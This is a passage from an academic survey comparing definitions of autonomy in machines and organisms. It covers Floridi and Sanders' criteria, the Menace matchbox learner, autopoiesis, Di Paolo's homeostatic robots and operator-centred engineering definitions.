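Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991), in *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, propose a more specific version of this condition, which they call freedom from programming. Once the entity exists, others can influence its structure only by stimulating its senses. It can learn and people can teach it, but nobody needs to program it. Taken strictly, the condition would deny autonomy to a person during brain surgery. Covrigaru and Lindsay avoid this by treating freedom from programming as one piece of evidence among several (others are robustness, varied behaviour and selective attention), none of which is necessary.

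Franklin and Graesser's own definition, which has a different emphasis, requires an autonomous agent to be part of an environment, to sense it and act on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", and to act in a way that affects what it senses later. A payroll program does not qualify, because its output does not normally affect its later input and because it runs once and then lies idle until someone calls it again. A spelling checker run on a finished document fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects text as a person types might qualify.

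A thermostat also meets Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent, and so does a bacterium. They accept both results, and say that adopting any definition risks strange cases at the extremes. They explicitly allow agents that consult no internal model, and they list learning as optional, along with the ability to move from one computer to another. But they do require a loop from action back to sensation. This is the feedback loop of the cyberneticists, except that it need not reduce errors. The heater with the backwards valve also senses the results of its own actions, so it too is an agent, though a very bad one, if its agenda is still to warm the room.

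Franklin and Graesser leave the word "autonomy" out of the body of this definition because they think acting on one's own agenda already amounts to it. The agenda may come from evolution or from a designer. They test the idea on an agent whose only drive is to do what George tells it. It consults George and then does as he says, and each step serves that drive. They conclude that even this agent acts autonomously, though they place it on the fuzzy boundary of the concept. If obedience can be an agent's own agenda, then "own" excludes hardly anything, and the definition has to rely on the loop to distinguish autonomous agents from other systems.

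### The chess computer's one goal

Covrigaru and Lindsay would not call a thermostat autonomous. They start by asking why most people consider a dog autonomous but not a chess computer, although the computer does something far harder. They argue that unpredictability cannot be the difference, because on the standard scientific view dogs are as deterministic as computers, and even simple deterministic mechanisms can be unpredictable.

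They answer that the chess computer can only do one thing, so it never has to choose what to do. An autonomous system needs several top-level goals and the ability to choose among them. The subgoals that a problem-solving program sets itself don't count, because they depend on the goal above them. The goals don't have to be new. Someone who chooses between television and the cinema has made an autonomous decision, even though both options already existed. Acquiring goals isn't enough to make a system autonomous, since the Unix operating system acquires one whenever a user starts a process, and few people would call Unix autonomous.

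A chess program that improved with every game would be adaptive in this report's sense but would fail Covrigaru and Lindsay's test. Their argument relies heavily on what ordinary people are inclined to say, and they admit that autonomy is "in the eye of the beholder". But they identify a requirement missing from the adaptive definition, that a machine be able to set one purpose aside for another.

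They also run into homeostasis from an unexpected direction. They define a goal as a pair

G = {s_c, S_f}

where s_c is the system's current state and S_f is a set of final states that does not contain s_c. Reaching any state in S_f ends the goal. This suits winning at chess. But Covrigaru and Lindsay point out that it leaves out an important class of goals, those of a system that is already in the set and has to stay there. Keeping a room at 20 degrees is one of these. The purposes that a homeostatic clause protects are of this kind, and no final state ever ends them.

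### Three criteria where the adaptive definition has one word

Floridi and Sanders (2004), two members of Oxford's Information Ethics Group, give the account closest in vocabulary to the adaptive definition. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, they asked whether a machine without a mind could be a source of moral good and evil, so they needed a notion of agent that didn't mention minds. They settled on three criteria. An agent is interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing state, autonomous if it can change state without a stimulus, and adaptable if it can change the transition rules by which its state changes. Taddeo and Blanchard later drew their definition for weapons from these criteria.

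To show the differences, let x = 0 in the earlier transition rule s′ = f(s, x) stand for a moment when nothing arrives from outside.

- Interactivity: the input makes a difference, so f(s, x) ≠ f(s, 0) for some state and some input.
- Autonomy: the state can change when nothing arrives, so f(s, 0) ≠ s for some state.
- Adaptability: the rule f itself changes.

Floridi (2013), in *The Ethics of Information*, restates the criteria with small changes. Interactivity now means that the agent and its environment can act on each other, and adaptability requires that the agent's interactions bring about the change in the rules. He illustrates the combinations with things that an observer might watch through a video camera for thirty seconds:

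| Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable | Floridi's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Rock |
| No | No | Yes | None |
| No | Yes | No | Pendulum |
| No | Yes | Yes | Solar system |
| Yes | No | No | Postbox, mill |
| Yes | No | Yes | Thermostat |
| Yes | Yes | No | Juggernaut |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Alice, a human being |

Only Alice is an agent. The thermostat is an odd entry because a half-minute video is hardly long enough to show its rule changing. A few pages later, Floridi describes a hospital thermostat that monitors both the patients and the temperature, and he classifies it as neither autonomous nor adaptable.

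On this account, a machine that takes inputs and updates its internal state is only interactive. The adaptive definition therefore uses one word, "autonomy", where Floridi and Sanders use three. Its clauses on input and state update describe interactivity, and the stronger reading of output adjustment comes close to adaptability. Floridi and Sanders reserve "autonomy" for the remaining property, the ability to change state without an outside prompt, and no clause of the adaptive definition requires it.

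The heater with both the running total and the sign rule shows what is lost in the merger. If the shortfall counts as its input, the heater has no input when the room is at exactly 20 degrees, and the total stays the same. The controller is interactive, and the sign rule makes it adaptable, but it never changes state without input. A central-heating timer moves through its states all day whatever happens in the house, so it is autonomous in Floridi and Sanders's sense but neither interactive nor adaptable. The heater would have all three properties if it also had a timer that lowered the target at night.

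The timer and the pendulum change spontaneously, but few people would call either of them self-governing, which favours the adaptive definition's usage. Floridi himself does not keep to the narrow sense. He says that autonomy gives an agent some independence from its builders, and his example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose programmers he considers only indirectly responsible for its win. He writes that it had "learnt" from so many games that they could not explain its play in the language of chess. But this is a case of learning, which comes under adaptability, and it reflects Russell and Norvig's idea that autonomy grows as experience replaces the designer's knowledge.

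The adaptive definition is also more demanding in some respects. Floridi's adaptability criterion covers any change in the transition rules, including a change for the worse, such as the heater's flip of sign in very cold weather. His criteria don't mention purposes or homeostasis, and he leaves goals out deliberately. He answers the complaint that artificial agents have no goals by saying that one could easily add goal-directed behaviour to the criteria and that suitable machines would meet them. But he thinks the account works better for groups and organisations without it.

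### Levels of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders say that all three criteria apply only relative to a level of abstraction. In another 2004 paper, *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, they define a level of abstraction as a finite, non-empty set of observables. An observable is a variable with a stated set of possible values and a statement of what feature of the system it represents. Someone describing a traffic light to a driver might use one observable with the values red, amber and green, while someone building the light would use a wavelength.

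A system can seem to behave differently depending on what an observer leaves out. Floridi and Sanders imagine watching chess while seeing only which column each piece is in. Because the observer is missing half of the information, a rook that moves along its column appears to stay where it is, and whether a move captures anything looks like a matter of chance, even though the players are not moving at random.

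### A machine that learns noughts and crosses

Floridi's main illustration is Menace (Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine), a machine that learns to play noughts and crosses by trial and error. Michie (1963) describes it in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*. He first built it from matchboxes and coloured beads, so it needed no electricity, and later simulated it on a computer.

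As Floridi explains it, Menace plays noughts and moves first. It has one matchbox for each of the 304 positions in which it may have to move, counting mirror images and rotations as the same position. The beads in a box stand for the legal moves, with one colour for each square. To make a move, the operator finds the box for the current position, takes out a bead at random and puts a nought on the matching square. The operator takes out at most five beads in a game. If Menace loses, the operator removes the bead for each move it made. If the game is a draw, the operator puts each bead back in its box with one more of the same colour, and if Menace wins, with three more.

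Suppose the box for the empty board starts with four beads for each of the three possible openings (corner, edge and centre), so each opening has a one in three chance. Menace opens at the edge and loses, so one edge bead is removed. In the next game it opens in the centre and wins, so three centre beads are added. The box now holds four corner beads, three edge beads and seven centre beads, and the chance of a centre opening has risen from a third to a half. According to Floridi, a losing move becomes impossible after enough games.

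Someone who watches a single game sees the board before and after each of Menace's moves. Menace is interactive because it answers its opponent. Floridi also counts it as autonomous because its choice of move appears undetermined. It isn't adaptable, because an observer can't see a change in how it chooses from one game alone.

Someone who watches a whole tournament, with the boxes still out of sight, can use statistics to see that centre openings become more common and losses rarer. The rule for choosing a move in each position has evidently changed, so Menace is adaptable and now meets all three criteria.

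Once the observer looks inside the boxes and reads the operator's instructions, the bead counts become part of Menace's state. The chance of a move is b/B, where b is the number of beads for that move and B is the total number in the box. This rule is the same before the first game and after the thousandth, and so are the instructions for adding and removing beads. The apparent change of rule was only a change of state, so to this observer Menace is no longer adaptable and no longer an agent.

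The same difficulty arose earlier with the adjustable number p, which a critic could describe as just more state. Floridi treats this difficulty in two incompatible ways. When he introduces adaptability, he says that it may follow from the other two criteria if an agent stores its transition rules in a part of its state that the observer can see. But when he discusses Menace, he rules out adaptability if the observer can see that the rule depends on the state.

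His use of "autonomous" also shifts. Apart from its opening move, Menace moves only after its opponent does, so it hardly changes state without a stimulus. It is autonomous only in that the stimulus does not determine its move. A roulette wheel would also meet that condition, so Covrigaru and Lindsay's warning about unpredictability applies.

### Is autonomy in the observer's choice of level?

Menace stops being an agent when someone opens the boxes, even though the machine has not changed. That seems to make autonomy a fact about the observer. Floridi accepts that a commercial learning program is likewise an agent for a customer who cannot read its code but not for a programmer who can. A company could apparently control whether its product is an agent by keeping the code secret or publishing it.

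Other examples are even further from what anyone looking for autonomous agents had in mind. Floridi describes a paint whose electrical properties change when vibrations threaten to crack the structure beneath it. An observer who measures only those properties sees changes that nothing seems to cause, so the paint is autonomous but not an agent. It becomes an agent if the observer also has data on the vibrations, but stops being one if the observer has a model of how the paint works as well. A pendulum almost qualifies as an agent too. Floridi and Sanders call it autonomous when the observer ignores gravity and air resistance, adaptive when the observer includes air resistance, and interactive when the observer also hears it whistle through the air.

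Floridi replies that every definition depends on a level of abstraction. When everyone shares the same level, people stop noticing it and take the definition to be absolute. Alan Turing fixed a level, a typed conversation, and asked what could pass for intelligent there instead of defining intelligence. Floridi also argues that some levels are unsuitable. People choose a level for a reason, and that reason needs justifying. He intends his examples to show where the argument should take place, not to encourage relativism.

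The formal method supports him up to a point. Once someone has fixed the observables, the answer is no longer a matter of choice, and a person who claimed to see learning in a single game would be wrong. The levels can also fit together in what Floridi and Sanders call a nested gradient, where every observation at the finer level corresponds to exactly one at the coarser level. The tournament watcher and the person with the open boxes can then agree on every fact about Menace and disagree only about whether to call one of those facts a change of rule.

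Floridi has a further argument against anyone who insists on the most detailed level. If an agent stopped being one as soon as somebody could trace its behaviour to its design, neuroscience might one day force us to conclude that human beings are not moral agents either. Examining Alice's brain would disqualify her as an agent, just as opening the matchboxes disqualifies Menace. This is a good argument against always preferring the most detailed level, but it doesn't support the customer's level in particular, and not having seen a program's code is a poor reason to call it autonomous.

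*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a reply to Floridi and Sanders, presses this point by contrasting the user's view with the designer's. It considers machines that follow a table of instructions, which the machine may or may not be able to modify. If a machine cannot modify its table, the designer's view is enough to distinguish it from a human being, and the designer is fully responsible for what it does, however independent it looks to the user. The formal definition also has a gap. It defines a level of abstraction as a set of observables, which does not include the reason for choosing them, although Floridi's reply depends on that reason. *On Floridi's Method of Levels of Abstraction* (2014) raises the related question of how anyone should specify a level.

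Modifiable tables suggest a way to keep the idea of adaptation even when an observer can see inside Menace's matchboxes. If the operator of a second Menace always put the drawn bead back and never added or removed any, its bead counts would never change, and it would play each opening as often at the end of a tournament as at the start. An observer could tell the original Menace from this copy with the boxes closed, by the shift in how often it plays each opening, or with them open, by the shift in its bead counts. Whether the observer treats the beads as part of the rule or part of the state has no effect on whether experience has changed the way Menace plays. The adaptive definition can rely on that difference if its user states which responses should change and over what period. Some researchers have tried to replace such stipulations with information measures of self-determination.

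## The biological view that an autonomous system must maintain itself

On the biological view, an autonomous system gets its purposes from maintaining itself. Menace doesn't qualify, because its matchboxes last just as long whether it wins or loses. Nothing in the machine depends on which responses count as better, so anyone who applies the adaptive definition to it has to specify them. A machine that adapts to a purpose its designer supplied is still carrying out the designer's purpose, however much it learns.

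Barandiaran and Moreno (2008), in *Adaptivity*, argue for this view by asking what is adjusting when people call something adaptive, and what makes the adjustment good. A liquid adjusts to its container, but nobody would say that it does so well or badly. A thermostat can do well or badly, but only because its owner wants the room at 23 degrees. Barandiaran and Moreno regard talk of a thermostat's or a target-seeking missile's purpose as a metaphorical shortcut. They do not count a remote-controlled robot as adaptive, because the adaptivity belongs to the operator.

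A living cell maintains itself. Pumps in its membrane keep certain chemicals at the concentrations its reactions need, and those reactions produce the membrane. If the pumps fail, the reactions slow down or stop, and the cell soon dies. A process in the cell therefore works well or badly depending on whether it helps the cell survive, regardless of what an observer might want from it.

Barandiaran and Moreno trace the difference to thermodynamics. A rock lasts without doing anything, but a cell, like a whirlpool, lasts only while matter and energy flow through it, so it always needs something from its surroundings. Its goals are the conditions it must maintain to exist, whereas a thermostat would still exist if someone disconnected it from the boiler.

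### Autopoiesis and operational closure

In the 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named this circular organisation autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self" and "making". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, which continually regenerate the network and make the system a distinct unit in its surroundings. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it produces cars but buys its machinery.

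Froese and colleagues point out that Maturana and Varela also described autopoiesis as a kind of homeostasis. The variable the system holds constant is its own organisation. A cell replaces its molecules all the time, but the pattern of reactions among them stays the same.

In 1979 Varela proposed that every autonomous system is organisationally closed, a property later writers usually call operational closure. The processes of such a system depend on one another to keep going and together form a recognisable unit, but they need not physically build anything. This criterion is wider than autopoiesis, which would exclude societies and robots because they do not manufacture themselves chemically.

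*How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour* (Di Paolo and Iizuka, 2007) gives a step-by-step way to check whether a system is operationally closed. The first step is to list the system's processes and draw an arrow to each one from whatever it needs to continue. The system is operationally closed if every process has at least one arrow from another process in the system. Arrows may also come from outside, so a closed system need not be isolated. The paper's example is an autocatalytic cycle, a set of chemical reactions that sustains itself. In a simple case, substance A helps to make B, B helps to make C, and C helps to make A. The cycle keeps going as long as it has raw materials, and any reaction either belongs to it or does not.

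They add that the system must be precarious, which means that its processes would run down if they were on their own under the same physical conditions. A membrane, for example, decays when the reactions that renew it stop. The room heater could be called operationally closed if its signals count as processes, since the pump affects the thermometer reading, the reading affects the controller, and the controller affects the pump. But it is not precarious, because the thermometer would keep measuring and the controller would keep calculating without the pump.

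Di Paolo and Iizuka expect that the definition may need refining to capture what physical self-construction adds. An autocatalytic cycle in a flask is operationally closed, but they think it gives no basis for talking about behaviour or agency, whereas a self-built body does.

### Why Di Paolo added adaptivity

Autopoiesis has no degrees. Varela wrote, "Either a system is an autopoietic system or it is not." A starving cell and a well-fed cell are therefore equally autopoietic until the starving one dies. The concept separates life from disintegration, but it does not explain how a living thing could detect that it was in danger or respond in time.

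A simple system can survive some disturbance without detecting anything. Barandiaran and Moreno give the examples of candle flames and hurricanes, which tolerate a limited range of conditions and vanish outside it. In 2005 Di Paolo proposed a further property, adaptivity, that such systems lack. When an adaptive system is close enough to the limits of its viability, it distinguishes between moving towards a limit and moving away from it. If it is moving towards a limit, it acts to slow or reverse that movement before it gets there.

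Let v be an essential variable, L the lowest value at which the system can survive, and d = v − L its margin. Suppose that two cells each have 12 units of stored energy and die at 10, so each has a margin of 2. One is losing a unit per minute and the other is gaining a unit per minute. Both are alive, so autopoiesis does not distinguish them. If the cells are adaptive, the one losing energy will respond to the fall in d by reversing or at least stopping it within two minutes. The one gaining energy does not need to respond. Even Ashby's homeostat does not meet this standard, because its switches step whenever a magnet is beyond the limit, including when the magnet is already on its way back.

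Barandiaran and Moreno illustrate the distinction with bacteria. *Buchnera aphidicola* lives inside insects, where conditions hardly change, and its adaptive mechanisms have largely degenerated. It produces and maintains itself, but they count it as neither an adaptive system nor an agent. *Escherichia coli* normally feeds on glucose. When glucose runs short and lactose is plentiful, it switches on dormant genes that let it digest lactose. Barandiaran and Moreno call this adaptive but not agency, since the changes are mainly internal. The same bacterium swims towards food. It alternates between tumbling at random and moving forwards, compares the concentration of food with what it was a moment earlier, and changes how its flagella rotate. They count this as agency because the bacterium improves its situation by changing its relation to its surroundings.

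They argue that adaptivity requires a regulator that is partly independent of what it regulates. For example, the genes for digesting lactose can stay dormant while ordinary metabolism runs, and the chemical pathway that controls swimming is separate from the reactions that build the cell. If regulation were spread through those reactions, the cell would have no way to compare its alternatives.

Adaptivity in this sense differs from adaptation as this report uses the word. A swimming bacterium needs internal state to retain a trace of the earlier concentration, but it can follow the same rule all its life. The biological view therefore requires less learning than the adaptive definition does, though it is much stricter about purpose.

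### Barandiaran's definition and a later definition of agency

Barandiaran's 2003 definition requires a system to maintain its essential variables homeostatically by modifying its own behavioural interaction with its environment. It also requires the control of behaviour to be partly independent of metabolism.

The requirement of self-modification excludes regulation by others. If a chick's temperature stays within limits only because its mother sits on it, the chick is not regulating itself. In an animal that regulates itself, signals from the essential variables, such as hunger, heat and pain, change how the nervous system connects sensation with movement. Barandiaran holds that an animal's autonomy increases with its capacity to restructure itself in this way.

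Metabolism builds the nervous system but does not determine what it does from moment to moment, because the chemical reactions that build a body are too slow to steer a large animal while it moves. Metabolism affects the nervous system afterwards, through the matter and energy that the animal's behaviour has or has not brought in.

Barandiaran's definition is the best support in the literature for the adaptive definition, since it combines state, self-modification and homeostasis in one account. But the two definitions use homeostasis differently. In the adaptive definition, homeostatic feedback keeps a machine to purposes it already has, whereas in Barandiaran's, keeping the essential variables within limits is itself the purpose, and the feedback serves no other.

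Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, developed these ideas into three conditions. An agent must be an individual that marks itself off from its surroundings by its own activity. It must sometimes be the source of its interaction with them, and it must regulate that interaction by a norm it can meet or fail to meet. They define an agent as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment and so helps to sustain itself. A cell acts when it pumps ions out, but not when water seeps through its membrane by osmosis. The room heater is a source of change in the room, but it does not mark itself off from its surroundings, and its norm is the temperature set on its dial.

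### Behavioural and constitutive autonomy

Froese and colleagues divide the conflicting uses of "autonomy" into two kinds. Behavioural autonomy concerns what a system does. Some writers require only that the system work without continuous human intervention, others that it satisfy goals, and others that its behaviour be robust and flexible. A system can be autonomous in any of these senses even if a designer decided what counts as the system. Constitutive autonomy concerns how a system is organised, and requires that it produce its own identity, as a cell does.

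They argue that so many systems meet the behavioural criteria that the word "autonomy" could become meaningless, and that the constitutive criterion is precise but applies mainly to organisms. They propose treating the behavioural and constitutive criteria as separate dimensions.

The behavioural dimension is a matter of degree, and Froese and colleagues mention that part of it can be measured by the time a system takes to return to its usual state after a disturbance. In the earlier room heater example, half of any disturbance disappears in about 1.4 hours with feedback and about 6.9 hours without it. The constitutive dimension is harder to grade because Varela claims that nothing can be partly autopoietic. Some theorists have tried, for instance by counting how many of the constraints on a system are generated by the system itself.

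Froese and colleagues also mention a scale, which they owe to Barry McMullin, that runs from negative feedback through homeostasis to autopoiesis. It leads from an engineer's use of "autonomy" to a biologist's. The adaptive definition, with its homeostatic clause, falls in the middle. They warn that the scale needs more exact definitions before anyone can measure with it, and the examples told so far suggest a further problem:

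| System | Regulates itself | Produces its own parts |
|---|---|---|
| Toilet tank | Yes, by a fixed rule | No |
| Homeostat | Yes, and changes its own settings | No |
| *Buchnera aphidicola* | Hardly | Yes |
| *Escherichia coli* | Yes, inside and by moving | Yes |

*Buchnera* is at the top of the scale but copes with less than the homeostat does. A single scale cannot represent both facts, which is a good reason to keep the two dimensions separate.

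### The robot with inverted sensors

In *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000), Di Paolo tried to demonstrate that homeostasis inside a machine can support its behaviour outside, using a simulated robot that moves towards lights. A psychological experiment that J. G. Taylor published in 1962 inspired the work. In that experiment, a person wore spectacles that distorted the visual field and gradually learned to act normally with them on.

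The robot has a light sensor on each side and a small neural network that drives its motors. Di Paolo set the network's parameters using artificial evolution, in which a program randomly varies the parameters of many candidate controllers, scores them and breeds from the best. Robots scored higher for reaching a long series of lights and for keeping the activity of each artificial neuron within fixed bounds. A neuron's connections change only while its activity is outside those bounds.

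A follow-up study shows how such a rule works. Santos, Husbands and Froese, in *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with Different Environmental Conditions* (2010), kept as close to Di Paolo's method as they could, but used only three neurons. One of their rules for changing the connection from neuron j to neuron i is

Δw = δ η p z_j z_i

where w is the strength of the connection, z_j and z_i are the outputs of the two neurons, η is a rate that evolution sets, and δ is a factor that stops w from going beyond −8 or 8. The important term is p. It is zero while the activity of neuron i, measured from a baseline, lies between −2 and 2, so that the whole product is zero and w stays the same. Outside that range, p takes a positive or negative value and the connection grows stronger or weaker. Ashby's critical states worked in much the same way, except that his parameters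 jumped at random and these ones move by small steps.

Once Di Paolo had evolved robots that worked, he swapped their left and right sensors. This is the same kind of fault as the heater's backwards valve, because it turns a correction into an error. At first the robots could no longer reach lights. In most cases the failure also drove neurons out of bounds, and their connections began to change. After long periods of bad performance, robots approached lights again with their sensors still swapped. They also recovered from drastic changes to the strength of their sensors and motors.

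Not every robot recovered. Di Paolo and Iizuka later wrote that only some of the agents that evolve under such conditions have the necessary link between their performance and their internal stability. The mechanism responds only to neurons that leave their bounds, not to the light itself, so a robot whose neurons stayed within bounds while it drove away from the light would never start to change. Keeping neurons within bounds therefore does not guarantee successful behaviour. Stolting and Beer (2025), in *When Can Activity-Dependent Homeostatic Plasticity Maintain Circuit-Level Dynamic Properties*, make a similar point about real neural circuits, where behaviour often requires more than a moderate level of activity.

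Santos and colleagues tested a harder task, in which the sensors switched between normal and inverted every 250 seconds over a life of 15,000 seconds. At the first inversion, their best agent mostly turned on the spot until its sensors returned to normal. Its performance with inverted sensors then improved over about 10,000 seconds, until it could approach lights in either condition without further instability. Its neurons had also come to behave differently under normal vision, but an observer watching only the robot's path could have missed this because the robot still reached the light.

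Di Paolo's experiment is the better evidence that internal homeostasis can restore a lost skill. His robots had evolved only with normal vision, so neither he nor the evolutionary process had prepared them for the fault they overcame. Santos and colleagues, by contrast, included the inversions in the evolutionary process, and their score favoured agents that failed with inverted sensors early in life and succeeded later, so evolution selected for the recovery.

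Neither experiment gives the robot a purpose of its own. Di Paolo chose light-seeking as the task, set the bounds for the neurons, and rewarded robots that sought light while keeping their neurons in bounds. A neuron that goes out of bounds can harm the robot only through what the programmed rule does next. If he had rewarded robots for avoiding lights while keeping their neurons in bounds, the same mechanism could have restored avoidance instead.

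### A machine that gives itself instructions

Di Paolo and Iizuka built an agent with a component that chooses its goals, to show what is wrong with supplying the missing purpose this way. The agent moves left and right beneath falling shapes, and an external signal determines whether it should catch circles and avoid diamonds or do the reverse. The best evolved agents succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time.

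They then replaced the external signal with a circuit of two artificial neurons inside the agent. The circuit oscillates on its own. When the agent sees a shape, the circuit settles at a high or low value, depending on where it was in its cycle and what the sensors detect, and that value becomes the instruction. The agent now sometimes catches a circle and sometimes avoids it, so an observer might call it capricious.

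Di Paolo and Iizuka reject this as a model of autonomy. The circuit could just as well sit in another room and send its instructions by remote control, so putting it inside the agent only replaces a human controller with a mechanical one. They conclude that autonomy depends on how the whole system is organised and is not a function that one part can perform.

If location is all that matters, the thought experiment also implies that a person would become less autonomous if a future surgeon moved a piece of their brain to another room and connected it by radio. That is not obviously true. The two cases differ because the piece of brain developed with the body, responds to what happens to the body and dies if the body stops supplying it, whereas the oscillating circuit is unaffected by whether the agent catches anything.

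As a better approach, Di Paolo and Iizuka describe a robot that can seek either of two kinds of light. Each of its neurons has two sets of bounds, and evolution selects for robots whose neurons stay within one set while the robot approaches light A and within the other while it approaches light B. No component stores a preference. The robot should keep to one kind of light because doing so keeps its neurons stable, and switch when something upsets that stability. They call this a model of autonomy, not an instance of it.

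### Machines with needs of their own

A robot's battery already gives it something like a need. Di Paolo and Iizuka describe successive ways of building a robot that keeps itself charged, each requiring the designer to specify less. The designer can tell the robot to go to a green light when the battery is low, reward it for keeping the battery charged by any means, or reward it only for exploring indefinitely. As the designer specifies less, the robot may evolve to use a source of energy that the designer had not intended.

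Specifying less does not reliably produce more autonomy, though. In an experiment by Tuci, Quinn and Harvey, a robot had to find a goal that it could not see from a distance. A light stood near the goal in half the trials and far from it in the other half, so a robot could learn early which arrangement it was in. When the score counted only how often the robot found the goal, the robots ignored the light, always went the same way and succeeded half the time. To evolve robots that learned, the experimenters had to start by giving extra rewards for approaching the light, then remove those rewards later in the evolutionary process.

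A robot's need for power is also weaker than an animal's need for food, because a robot with a flat battery can be recharged a year later and carry on, while a starved animal cannot be revived. In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio propose to narrow this gap by making robots vulnerable. They suggest building robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that a robot could detect damage and strain throughout its body and would have a condition of its own to look after. Their article does not report an experiment with such a robot.

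*Life-inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents* (2023), by Lee and colleagues, applies the idea to software. Interoception is the sensing of the body's internal state. The paper proposes that an artificial agent should represent its internal and external environments separately and learn to regulate the internal one, with rewards that depend on its needs. This proposal is also theoretical, as is the 2026 *Interoceptive machine framework*. Experimenters have tested one idea in this section, the regulation of artificial neurons, in simulated robots. Building a machine whose body depends on its own behaviour, as Man and Damasio envisage, would be a much larger step.

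It is unclear whether software could even take that step. A programmer can give an agent a number called "energy" and end the program when the number reaches zero, but can also restore the number or start the same program again. Researchers have simulated autopoietic systems since 1974, and Froese and colleagues report a continuing dispute over whether any such simulation could itself be autopoietic or could only model autopoiesis.

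A machine with real needs would have purposes of its own, which might conflict with its owner's. Suppose a cleaning robot's body deteriorated unless the robot spent half the day in a warm place. Feedback that kept its body in good condition would sometimes take it away from its cleaning. The adaptive definition assumes that homeostatic feedback serves the machine's purposes, but this is certain only if the machine's purpose is to stay in good condition.

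### Whether the origin of a purpose matters

A defender of the adaptive definition can reply that the origin of a goal does not affect how it works now. If lightning struck a scrapyard and assembled a target-seeking missile, the missile would steer exactly as one from a factory does. Ashby made a related point when he noted that natural selection, not the cat, set the limits of the cat's skin temperature.

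The reply is correct, but the careful versions of the biological view do not depend on origins. Barandiaran holds that a process has a function because of what it contributes to the system's self-maintenance now, and he explicitly rejects theories that define a function by its evolutionary history. A chemist who assembled a working bacterium from bottled ingredients would therefore have made an autonomous system, and the lightning would not have. Di Paolo and Iizuka do say that a system can only follow the laws in its design if a designer has fully specified its identity. But they add the condition that the system cannot regenerate itself by its own actions, and the argument depends on this condition.

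The defender can then ask why regenerating oneself should matter to autonomy, since it makes no difference to how a missile or a hawk corrects its course. Di Paolo and Iizuka answer that it affects how far a system can change. A designed machine may learn a great deal, but at some level it reaches a limit that somebody else built in, whereas a self-producing system's limits result partly from its own activity. This is plausible as a claim about how far a system can change, though they offer no way to measure the difference. Organisms also have limits they cannot remove, since no bacterium can give up its need for energy. Di Paolo and Iizuka accept this, and say that a system can influence its limits without being able to remove them.

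Survival also seems too narrow to be the source of every purpose. A hunger striker deliberately pushes an essential variable towards its limit, and most people would regard this as an exercise of autonomy. Under a strict reading of a definition based on metabolism, the strike is a malfunction. Di Paolo and Iizuka avoid this result by allowing autonomy at several levels, up to social interaction. Metabolism makes the higher levels possible but does not determine what happens in them, so a commitment can sustain itself even when it harms the body. This account accommodates the hunger striker, but it also weakens the case against machine autonomy. If a pattern of behaviour can be autonomous without producing a body, a machine might be able to support such a pattern.

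### Whether the view excludes machines by definition

Varela, Maturana and Uribe wrote in 1974 that the machines of their day were non-autonomous by constitution, because their existence as units did not depend on what they did. Froese and colleagues think that, if one accepts the constitutive criterion, the same is still true of all current robots and most, if not all, artificial agents. An engineer may suspect that this conclusion follows only from how the biologists define autonomy.

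However, the criterion does not refer to machines or require a system to be natural. Varela thought that people could in principle make autopoietic systems at will, and chemists have tried since the early 1990s to create models of cellular life in the laboratory. Di Paolo and Iizuka see no contradiction in designing something that must constitute itself, as long as the designer sets up the right materials and conditions and lets the system form, much as a gardener does. Present machines are thus excluded because of how people have built them so far, and a successful experiment could change that.

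The objection still holds in that the criterion is of little use for comparing machines. It classes a thermostat, a chess program and a robot that can find its way across a desert as equally non-autonomous, but counts a bacterium that can barely respond to change as autonomous. People who study robot behaviour have usually avoided this problem by making a simplifying assumption. Randall Beer, whose work Froese and colleagues discuss, assumes that an animal exists and has certain limits of viability, then studies how it behaves within them. He admits that separating behaviour from self-production is somewhat artificial, because an animal's behaviour is closely tied to the way its body produces itself.

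The adaptive definition implicitly relies on Beer's assumption. If a designer may choose which internal variable the machine regulates, the heated house and Di Paolo's robot can both satisfy the homeostatic clause, and the definition describes behavioural autonomy. But if the machine's existence must depend on regulating that variable, neither satisfies the clause, and nor does the homeostat.

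## Two views that do not make adaptation the test

On the operator-centred view, a machine is autonomous if it can do its job without help. An engineer needs to know this when deciding whether to leave a machine running overnight. A machine with a fixed program may be safe to leave, while one that learns may not be, so the adaptive definition requires something unnecessary. The reflective view starts from what makes a person self-governing. By that standard, the adaptive definition requires too little, because a machine could adapt for years without examining what it is for.

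### Independence from an operator

In 2016, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni put the operator-centred view concisely. They defined machine autonomy as a computer's ability to follow a complex algorithm in response to its surroundings, "independently of real-time human input". Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) quote this definition in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* and illustrate it by contrasting a self-driving car, which finds its own way, with a remote-controlled car, which needs someone at the controls the whole time.

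The important term is "real-time". Even if programmers wrote every rule the self-driving car follows, it can still count as autonomous as long as nobody has to step in while it drives. Russell and Norvig's measure would rate such a car as less autonomous because it relies on its designers' knowledge.

Official vocabularies often take the operator-centred view. The British standards body BSI (2024) treats autonomy as a scale of human oversight and control. Under the EU's machinery rules, a mobile machine is autonomous if it has a mode in which all its essential safety functions work without an operator's permanent interaction. The German research institute bidt objects that such a machine would stop being autonomous as soon as one safety function was no longer guaranteed. It argues that it would be more natural to say the machine had stopped being safe.

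### Goals and uncertainties

In control engineering, *Control and Machine Intelligence for System Autonomy* (Antsaklis and Rahnama, 2018) defines autonomy as the ability to attain a set of goals under a set of uncertainties. *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* (Antsaklis, 2020) gives the full definition. A system is autonomous with respect to goals G under uncertainties U if it can achieve every goal in G despite everything in U, "by itself, without external intervention". Antsaklis deliberately does not specify how the system must achieve its goals, so it may use feedback, learning or neither.

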